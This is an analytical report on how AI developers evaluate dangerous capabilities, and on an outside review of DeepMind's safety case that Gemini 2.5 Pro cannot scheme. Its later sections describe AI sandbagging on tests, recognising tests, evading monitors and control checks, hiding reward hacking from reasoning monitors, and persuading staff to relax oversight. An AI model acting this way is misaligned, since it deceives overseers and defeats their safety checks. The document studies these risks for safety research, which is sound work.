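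For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, saturated and said it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". A few months later, in its report for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic used the test again and stated that the models were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier judgement or explaining the change. If the earlier judgement was right, the later result had no value as reassurance.

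The cyber results had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models could not solve professional-level capture-the-flag exercises often enough to be dangerous, but it didn't say what percentage would have been enough. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without internet access. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten. Readers could infer that Opus 4 was good at these tests, but not why Anthropic considered it safe. Google DeepMind gave no clear threshold either, though its model's scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible.

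A developer can reasonably defend a threshold that looks too high. Most of these tests are short and self-contained, while a real attack or weapons project takes months, involves physical work, and requires keeping track of many earlier decisions. A model could beat experts on every short test and still be poor at guiding someone through a whole project. This would justify setting the threshold well above expert level, but the developer then has to say so and explain at what level the danger begins. Otherwise it can give the same explanation after any score, and the test can't change the conclusion.

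### How one model can score 0.15 or 0.72

Google DeepMind at first reported that a model scored about 0.15 on the company's only test of AI research ability, with one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts, and the result was about 0.72.

A simple calculation shows how attempts can have such a large effect. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of solving a task, and each attempt is independent. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is

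1 − (1 − 0.15)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 0.28 for two attempts, 0.48 for four and 0.73 for eight. Real attempts are rarely independent, and DeepMind's score was not necessarily a plain success rate. If instead a model always solves the same 15% of tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing. A large rise with more attempts therefore means that many of the single-attempt failures were on tasks the model is able to solve.

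The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. Someone optimising a program can run ten versions and keep the fastest, so the score for several attempts is closer to real use. Someone following laboratory instructions may need weeks to discover that the instructions were wrong, which makes the single-attempt score more relevant. Many AI research tasks are like the first case. For this reason, Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten attempts on its AI research tests, but in 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI reported results for a single attempt.

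The choice of tester can matter just as much. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 and the earlier Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21. METR had previously scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same tasks. The gap between testers was ten times the gap between models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, which may well be true, but it didn't explain the difference. If the safety threshold had been 0.4, Sonnet 3.6 would have counted as safe on Anthropic's score and dangerous on METR's.

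Small changes to a test can reverse the ranking of two models. In 2026, Anthropic updated its version of the virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 had scored 0.59 on the old version and Claude Mythos 5 had scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, which is sensible because both models score well above the expert average of 0.22. The same caution applies whenever a developer cites a gap of a few points to argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one.

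### From "the model cannot" to "safeguards prevent it"

The argument that models are unable to give dangerous help with known biological weapons began to weaken in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give such help, and released it under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Within about three months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

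That concession changes what a developer has to prove. More biology scores won't help, since the developer already accepts that the model may be able to do harm. It has to show that dangerous people can't get at the ability, which requires at least the following claims:

- The safeguards cover the dangerous subjects. Most developers rely on classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones.
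- They are switched on for everyone except users with an approved exemption.
- A determined attacker can't get around them reliably enough to complete a project.
- If someone does find a way around them, the developer will notice and fix the problem before serious harm occurs.
- Nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

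All five have to hold. A developer might spend months attacking its own classifiers, but its safety case still fails if a criminal group can copy the model's weights.

Evidence about attacks is also hard to interpret when the attacks fail. Testers who find no serious weakness have shown that one is hard to find with their time and skill, but attackers keep inventing methods. In the cyber section of its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is much stronger evidence that the safeguards work if skilled people searched for months than if they searched for an afternoon, so readers need to know how much effort went into the search. The severity of a weakness also matters, because one forbidden answer is much less useful to an attacker than a method that works for every question a long project raises.

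In 2025, the companies published very uneven evidence for these claims. Anthropic and OpenAI described how their classifiers worked and gave test results. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI said it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were. Anthropic said its model weights were well protected against theft by organised crime groups, but its standard excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic added that exclusion shortly before it was due to meet the standard. OpenAI said only that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks of theft.

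For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, controls on exemptions, rewards for reporting weaknesses, threat monitoring, quick responses to jailbreaks, and security for the model weights. It concludes that these measures make the risk from known weapons low "but still not negligible". The list covers most of the claims above, but it isn't evidence that the measures work.

Some evidence comes only from real use. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The case shows that some people do use models in these ways and that monitoring can catch them. The share that Anthropic catches is unknown, because nobody can count the people it misses.

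### Results with and without safeguards

A single score can hide whether a developer is arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability or that safeguards keep people from using it. A model that could answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses nine in ten of them would score 8%. A model that refuses nothing but knows only 8% of the answers would get the same score. The two are equally safe until someone gets past the first model's refusals, at which point it would give an attacker ten times as many correct answers as the second.

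For this reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test both the model without safeguards and the version customers use, and report both results. The first result estimates the harm the model could cause if safeguards fail, and the second estimates how well the safeguards work. Both can underestimate the danger, since testers may not have elicited everything the model can do or tried every attack. The two results can combine in four ways.

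| | Safeguarded model refuses dangerous requests | Safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Risk is probably minimal, even if the developer releases the weights | May be safe now, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe through a controlled service, if the weights are secure | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |

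Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models. They used WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be useful for weapons. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, but the models hardly ever refused these questions, so the scores gave a minimum estimate of what the models knew. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

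| Model | Correct on multiple choice | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 and GPT-4o look alike in the first column, while o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look alike in the second, so anyone who saw only one column would have put two quite different models together. In Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues' summary *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), they apply limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. Under those limits, GPT-4o fails both, o1 might be safe to offer as a controlled service, and the other two pass both. They stress that the limits are arbitrary. If the knowledge limit were 80%, all four models would pass it and GPT-4o's compliance would be mainly a warning about its successors.

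The compliance test used plain requests rather than attacks, so o1's low figure is only weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker. Bowen and colleagues recommend a third kind of result, which measures how easily someone can get around the safeguards. Gemini 1.5 clearly needed one. Google had reported only on the model with safeguards, but its service at the time let customers retrain the model on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

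Among the developers' reports surveyed in early 2025, only OpenAI's card for o1 gave detailed results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, and Meta's published conclusion about weapons was one sentence long.

One objection is that a safety case needs only one sound argument. If a model can't help make a weapon even without safeguards, its refusal rate doesn't affect whether it is safe to release. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal results also help developers and governments plan for more capable models. That is a good reason to run the tests, but an inability argument still doesn't depend on the results. A safeguard argument needs both refusal and capability results, because the model's ability without safeguards determines how strong the safeguards have to be.

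Outside researchers now find it harder to test models without safeguards, because newer models may refuse even multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused two-thirds of the WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues gave it. Developers can train a helpful-only version, which is supposed to answer everything. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for work with experts and for its tests on known weapons, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

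### Safeguards that change after release

A capability result stays roughly valid until the model changes or elicitation improves, but a safeguard result can go out of date at any time because the developer can adjust a classifier without changing the model. In August 2026, about two months after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It still barred work with both peaceful and dangerous uses in fields such as virology and toxicology.

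Loosening the safeguards may have reduced safety only slightly if nearly all the blocked requests were harmless. The system card would still show the result of testing the launch version, but that test can't confirm that the reduction was small because it measured a different set of safeguards.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, now repeats its tests after models are released. Its benchmark, BioTIER, has 542 prompts written by specialists with PhD-level expertise, ranging from ordinary biology to subjects that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most results for models from ten developers were flat between 6 October and 5 November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This may be an improvement for users, but anyone relying on the launch results would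 need to check whether the model had also started refusing fewer hazardous prompts.

A claim that one model has the same safeguards as another needs a date, because safeguards can change after launch. Anthropic says it is deploying Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it has applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5's safeguards had been loosened the month before, so this could mean either the launch version or the looser one.

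### Which results decide the Opus 5.5 conclusion

Opus 5.5 is a useful example of how developers now reason. Anthropic relies on safeguards to prevent harm from known weapons (CB-1) and on the model's inability to help create novel ones (CB-2).

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons.

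The capability scores hardly affect the CB-1 classification. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model meets this threshold, and that it had conservatively treated less capable models as though they did. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a test of designing DNA that evades screening by the companies that make it, the model met all the criteria for one of ten targets, which is below even the "low concern" level. Anthropic would almost certainly have reached the same classification if these results had been reversed. Anthropic doubts that the DNA test reflects real success, plans to drop it, and reported it "for completeness".

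The CB-2 conclusion depends mostly on human judgement. Anthropic describes that judgement in more detail in the card for Mythos 5.1, the model it compares with Opus 5.5.

| Evidence on Mythos 5.1 | Result | Bearing on the claim that it can't replace rare experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by biology experts | Median of 2 out of 4 for useful help | Supports it |
| Ratings by chemistry experts | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert; one gave it 0 | Supports it, but the experts disagree widely |
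| Planning exercise on a crop disease | General biologists nearly matched specialists | Counts against it |
| Reviewers' notes on weaknesses | Few new ideas, overconfident plans, errors that need an expert to catch | Supports it, and carries the most weight |

On the experts' scale, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might have. No expert has yet given any model a 4. The absence of 4s is the clearest evidence for the claim, but the panel is small. The three chemistry experts' views range from "very weak" to knowledgeable, so one more opinion could change the overall assessment.

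In the planning exercise, five PhD-level biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap" in this scenario.

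This result is close to what CB-2 describes, but the specialists also had the model, they were not necessarily world leaders, and the teams only wrote plans. Specialists also noticed a trade-off between resistance genes, which the model didn't flag. Anthropic can therefore reasonably maintain its conclusion, although this result weighs against it.

The remaining evidence is a list of weaknesses. Reviewers found scaling errors by factors of ten or more, yields and doses that were guesses, and a tendency to settle on the same design however they phrased the request. The model usually corrected itself when challenged, so users who knew enough to challenge it got better answers. A team using the model would therefore still need an expert if only an expert can catch its mistakes.

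This argument depends on how well the tests elicited the model's abilities. Anthropic says the weaknesses also appeared in the normal model but may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version that the experts used. If so, the red-team work partly measured a fault of the test version. An automated test on designing RNA sequences raises a similar question. Human specialists could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), worth about $50. A well-funded team, the attacker in the CB-2 threat model, could spend thousands of times as much.

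### What the comparison with Mythos 5.1 adds

Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that kept the earlier model below CB-2. The modest difference is weak evidence by itself, because if Mythos 5.1 was just under the threshold, a modest improvement could put Opus 5.5 over it. The lack of improvement on those weaknesses is much stronger evidence, because the earlier judgement depended on them. But the argument doesn't cover all of the weaknesses, so a reader needs to know which ones improved and whether those that remain would be enough to stop a team.

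A comparison has an advantage over a single score. If testers gave both models the same tasks and tools, a test that is too easy or too hard affects both results, and the difference between them may still be informative. A comparison can also help a developer decide where to spend effort. Anthropic says it may omit expensive work, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Omitting this work is sensible if the cheaper tests can detect the relevant change. But automated scores are poor at detecting better judgement or more original ideas, which are the abilities that matter for CB-2.

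Anthropic often reasons by comparing a new model with an earlier one. It said that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model, and said much the same of Claude Sonnet 5. These comparisons build on one another. In June 2026, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement of Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models, and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 then made "modest capability gains" over Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 is a modest step from Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 is therefore two modest steps from an uncertain case. Five successive improvements of 10% compound to 61%, though no single comparison would look alarming.

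The CB-2 threshold has also changed. The earlier wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under version 3.3 of the RSP, a model reaches the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists through the whole process, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists it under the heading of an updated threshold. The new wording is more specific and therefore easier to test, but it also looks harder to reach, since a model could give an expert-backed team a great deal of help without replacing anyone on it. "Below CB-2" may therefore not mean the same thing in conclusions from before and after the change.

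### What would reverse the conclusion

For known weapons, Anthropic already assumes the model has the ability, so no capability result could make the conclusion worse. A failure of the safeguards would reverse it, for example if someone found a reliable way around the classifiers, if the classifiers were switched off for a group of ordinary users, or if the weights were stolen.

For novel weapons, the definitions suggest several findings that ought to reverse the conclusion. Experts might start giving the model a 4 for insight. A general team with no expert to catch the model's errors might produce a plan that independent specialists judged new and workable. Or testers might find that better tools, more computation or a better helpful-only version removed the model's weaknesses. Anthropic has not said how many such findings would be needed or how strong they would have to be.

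In an exercise reported with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The definition of CB-2 gives no basis for judging whether 30 days would matter. Mowshowitz, who quotes these figures, describes the overall process as gathering data and then judging by "vibes", and he doubts that it will give warning of the model that does cross the threshold.

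Reaching the CB-2 threshold might change less in practice than the definition implies, because Anthropic already applies expanded safeguards to Opus 5.5 that restrict research with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Anthropic would still need evidence that these safeguards hold against a well-funded team with its own AI experts, since safeguards that stop someone with a basic science degree may not stop such a team. Its present argument for novel weapons depends on not having to show this. METR's outside testing wouldn't provide the evidence, because METR assessed only AI research.

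### How far the 2025 criticisms still apply

Anthropic has partly addressed the complaint about unexplained results. For Mythos 5.1, it published definitions of both danger levels, the experts' scoring scale, benchmarks for notable scores, and the weaknesses on which it based its conclusion. It also stated its doubts about a test it was still using, which it had failed to do for LAB-Bench in 2025.

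The complaint about thresholds remains, and Anthropic has partly adopted the lack of a cut-off as policy. The third version of its RSP, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on whether a model passes or fails a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card. This makes sense because the models had saturated many of the tests, and a pass mark on a saturated test is worthless. But an overall assessment is harder to check than a score. Unless Anthropic says in advance what would change its mind, outsiders can't tell a careful judgement from one that would have been the same whatever the evidence.

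Poor elicitation also remains a concern, but how much it matters now depends on the claim. Underestimating a model's ability to help with known weapons no longer undermines the conclusion, because developers assume that ability and defend against it. An underestimate could still undermine the CB-2 conclusion, which rests entirely on a low estimate of the model's ability.

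## The Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case and its outside review

Readers have to piece together Anthropic's argument about novel weapons from different parts of a long card. In May 2025, Google DeepMind took the rarer step of publishing an inability argument in full, with its claims, its evidence and many of the researchers' doubts. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

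Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published the findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create.

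### The argument

The main claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Phuong and colleagues allow that the model might have hidden aims, but argue that it couldn't carry them out. They therefore don't have to prove that it has none, which nobody knows how to do.

The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant facts about one's own situation, such as what limits the developer has set, and to use them. The argument then has two premises:

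1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

Writing H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, this becomes:

H → (S and A)
not S, or not A
therefore, not H

The logic is valid, so any weakness must be in the premises. The first premise depends largely on an analogy with employees. According to Phuong and colleagues, ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under equally strict oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same. The three threats they consider are sabotage of the code, research and decisions of the company that uses the model. The second premise depends on tests.

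The second premise holds if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities, so it can be more likely to be true than the claim that the model lacks a particular one. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 70% sure that it lacks awareness, and the two judgments are independent. The chance that it lacks at least one is 1 − (0.2 × 0.3), or 94%. But if one ability were enough to cause severe harm, the developer would have to show that the model lacks both, and the chance would fall to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

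The reviewers recommend this stricter version. They point out that a model with stealth but no awareness could still do harm if someone put the relevant facts in its prompt, and that one with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight.

### Sixteen tests, but fewer pieces of evidence

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, the model has to achieve something it shouldn't without raising suspicion. The reviewers found that the five results differ greatly in value.

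| What the stealth test involves | How much the result supports the claim that the model lacks stealth |
|---|---|
| Breaking a rule and removing the traces | Meaningful support, because success requires several covert skills |
| Getting forbidden content past an automatic monitor | Meaningful support |
| Breaking rules to work faster, despite occasional checks | Little, because poor planning would give the same result |
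| Exploiting a pattern in the oversight | Close to none |
| Influencing a person's decision without detection | Close to none, because the test largely measures persuasion |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the first two. In DeepMind's results for the last, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, which is not reassuring. The reviewers describe the last two results as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim in one appendix and weak evidence against it in another, so these results probably shouldn't change anyone's view of the claim much.

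DeepMind compared the model with humans but tested few people, and their scores varied widely. Phuong and colleagues themselves advise taking the human scores "with a pinch of salt".

Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed most of the awareness tests. DeepMind later ran the same tests on Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the newer model solved three of the eleven, a result broadly similar to those of the 2.5 models.

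In nine of the eleven tests, the model must realise that its own settings prevent it from finishing a task, and change them. Of the other two, one involves a broken tool and the other involves information in log files. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests.

This greatly changes the weight of the evidence. Suppose a model without awareness is 1.5 times as likely to fail each test as a model with it. Eleven independent failures would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 86, while three would have a ratio of about 3.4.

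A model can also fail these tests for reasons unrelated to awareness. It might notice the setting but give up too early or use its tools badly, or it might understand its situation and not act on it. All eleven tests record what the model does, so their results can't show which of these explanations is correct.

### How the reviewers graded the evidence

For each claim, the reviewers compared how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They expressed this likelihood ratio in words, on a scale from strong confirmation through neutral to disconfirmation. They thought numbers would be too subjective and wouldn't settle the main disputes, which were about what the tests measure and whether the results hold in real use.

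They graded each set of tests on three criteria: proxy validity, which is much the same as construct validity; performance, meaning whether the results reliably show that the model did badly; and transfer to real use.

| Aspect | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate | Weak |
| Performance | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer | Weak | Weak |

The review's main finding is the difference between the last two rows. The evidence moderately supports the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly at the tasks DeepMind designed. It only weakly supports the claim that the safety case depends on, which is that the model lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter inside a company.

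Two of the six reviewers did this grading. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they didn't find the grades directly useful. The reviewers also deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias towards its own case. A neutral assessor might have given slightly higher grades, but the claim about real use would still have come out weaker, since it assumes that the tests work and that their results carry over.

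### Whether severe harm requires stealth

Even with better tests, the argument would fail if its first premise were false. To check that premise, the reviewers needed to know what "severe harm" meant, but the safety case doesn't define it. In a separate paper, DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity". Human extinction counts and a single self-driving car crash doesn't, but DeepMind leaves society to set the exact threshold within the wide range between them.

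Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore chose their own definition: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They then looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused harm on that scale without exceptional stealth.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a change made through a privileged channel got past the usual checks without any deception.

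Both of the reviewers' examples have flaws. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. The reviewers say CrowdStrike's outage cost at least $2 billion in the UK alone, but the headline of the source they cite gives £2.3 billion as an upper estimate. The worldwide loss still very probably exceeded $1 billion.

A more serious objection is that both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about deliberate, covert harm. But if an honest mistake can get past the checks and do this much damage, so could sabotage disguised as one. The saboteur would also need to go unnoticed only until the change took effect. The reviewers briefly mention a case that fits better, in which a trader at the French bank Société Générale hid unauthorised positions that cost the bank billions of euros.

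These cases show that "top human-level stealth" is probably too high a bar, so a model that falls short of it isn't necessarily safe. The cases don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could do what they describe.

The evidence DeepMind cites for the first premise is also thin. It says "threat modelling and examples" support the claim about human employees, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. It cites an expert consensus, based on two works, for the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness. One of those works also discusses failures that don't require situational awareness, such as a model learning the wrong goal in training.

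### What counts as the system

The safety case is about "AI model X in deployment Y", and the reviewers couldn't work out exactly what either term covered. The model could be only the trained network, or also the tools, memory and monitoring around it. "Internal" deployment could mean deployment to DeepMind's own staff or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

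The reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic internal system with eleven components, including the people who assign and approve work, the software that assembles prompts, stored memory, access controls and monitors. In their view, DeepMind's tests covered only one of these components, the language model.

That criticism is a little unfair, because the tests let the model act as an agent on a computer and edit files, and DeepMind's later runs also used scaffolding to improve its planning. But the tests mostly consisted of single sessions. An agent with long-term memory could learn about its workplace gradually, from documents and past tasks, without being good at working things out alone. Scaffolding that breaks a job into many small steps might produce a harmful sequence in which no single step looks suspicious. In either case, the system could have more awareness and stealth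 than the model showed in the tests.

Phuong and colleagues present an inability argument, but the unclear boundary obscures the fact that the case is also partly an argument from safeguards. The level of stealth a model would need depends on how good the oversight is, so the case needs evidence that the safeguards work. The reviewers found no description of who checks the model's work, how quickly they can stop it, or how often they miss something. The reviewers expect AI to be harder to oversee than employees, because it works faster, produces more than people can read, and runs in many copies that may all make the same mistake. DeepMind also lists several of these problems, along with the economic pressure to supervise less.

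### Evidence about the process

The safety case for the Sizewell B protection software used evidence about both the finished product and how people designed, built and changed it. DeepMind's case relies almost entirely on tests of the product. The reviewers think such tests alone can't justify the use of any system able to cause severe harm.

They describe four ways in which such a case can fail even if the tests are good:

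- The company changes the model after testing and doesn't repeat the tests, as CrowdStrike's outage shows can happen with an otherwise well-tested product.
- The testing software is faulty, or a model that writes code inside the company has tampered with it.
- Nobody has the authority to keep oversight strong when there is commercial pressure to weaken it.
- The people doing the safety work lack the necessary skill, or don't feel free to report problems.

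The first two affect whether readers can trust the test results at all. The third affects the premise about oversight, which DeepMind would have to keep true for as long as it uses the model.

The reviewers also doubt that tests could ever be enough. They note that other industries typically require systems that could cause severe harm to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing one in a thousand takes 4,603 successful tests, so by the same calculation one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion. Evidence about process wouldn't bring a current AI model anywhere near a one-in-a-billion failure probability either, so this standard would rule out every advanced model, not just Gemini 2.5 Pro.

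More modestly, process evidence can show whether a test result means what it appears to mean. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any model it released, in which the rewards took account of the model's written reasoning. During training, signs of reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the rewards didn't take account of the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same.

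Someone who tested only the finished model from the first run might read its reasoning, find little mention of cheating and conclude that the model had become more honest. They would need to know how the developer had trained the model to interpret what they read. Google discloses that it penalised long reasoning when training Gemini 3 Pro but, with minor exceptions, otherwise calculated rewards without looking at the reasoning.

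Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), published the same year as DeepMind's case, combines process and product evidence. It claims that Anthropic's models have weak deception abilities and lack consistent dangerous goals. The sections on these claims cover capability tests, a behavioural audit, monitoring and evidence from training methods. They also discuss twice whether deception by the model could have distorted this evidence.

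### When a model recognises a test

A model that detects it is being tested might behave differently than it would in real use. It could fail a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well in a propensity test only because it expects to be observed.

If a model may fail a test on purpose, a bad result is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose a model without the ability does badly 90% of the time, while a model that has it and tries its best does badly only 10% of the time. A bad result is then nine times as likely from the model without the ability, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. If the capable model recognises the test and fails on purpose half the time, it does badly 55% of the time and the ratio falls to about 1.6. If it always fails on purpose, the ratio is 0.9, and a bad result is very slight evidence that the model has the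 ability.

Sandbagging is an especially serious problem for DeepMind's case because its tests measure situational awareness and stealth, the abilities a model would need to defeat them. A model with more situational awareness is more likely to notice a test, and a stealthier one is better at hiding that it failed deliberately. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that such tests eventually stop being reliable, and that DeepMind gives no way to tell when this has happened. DeepMind acknowledges sandbagging as a weakness, but the reviewers found no measures in the case to detect or prevent it.

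Sandbagging takes a motive as well as awareness, and a model as weak as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which couldn't work out that its own settings were blocking it, seems unlikely to deceive successfully. This argument is plausible for a 2025 model, but it assumes that the model's failures were genuine, which is the point in dispute. Independent evidence would be better, such as results from extra training designed to bring out hidden abilities or from examining the model's internal workings.

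Newer models do recognise some tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with great autonomy, which matter most for claims about scheming.

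*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that recognising a test made Gemini behave more safely in some cases and less safely in others. The paper also found that when Gemini identifies a scenario as fictional, it tends to play along and may act the part of a misaligned AI. A bad result in such a test might therefore exaggerate the danger, so evaluators can't correct for test awareness simply by assuming that the real behaviour is worse.

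OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors. These two changes are worse in combination because overseers often learn that a model suspects a test from its written reasoning. If a model can keep such thoughts out of what it writes, the count of recognised tests is only a minimum, and the model may have recognised more.

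Mowshowitz says that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests, sometimes without saying so. A slight fall in GPT-6.2's scores on one level of biology tests makes him worry about sandbagging, though he has no direct evidence of it. He still expects monitors that see both the model's reasoning and actions to catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

If GPT-6.2 Astra recognises more of the alignment tests than its predecessor did, the two models' similar scores are weaker evidence that it behaves equally well in real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in May 2026 that evaluators now need deeper access to models' inner workings, because a model's awareness of being tested can undermine their assessments.

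### Whether DeepMind meant it as the basis for a release

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, which DeepMind may never have intended it to meet. They studied the case, the model card and DeepMind's safety framework, and still couldn't tell whether the case had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was research.

There are good reasons to read the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case as research. DeepMind published it in May 2025, after launching the model in late March without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported. It covers only internal use of the model and its immediate successors over about four months. In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its danger levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and didn't use them as criteria for accepting risk.

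However, the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the safety case when it reports that the model stayed below the level of concern. Publication in May also doesn't show that DeepMind did the work after the launch.

If the case was research, it is unfair to criticise DeepMind for not publishing a full hazard log or a calculation of the remaining risk. But the evidence would get the same grades, because an argument's purpose doesn't affect how well the tests support it.

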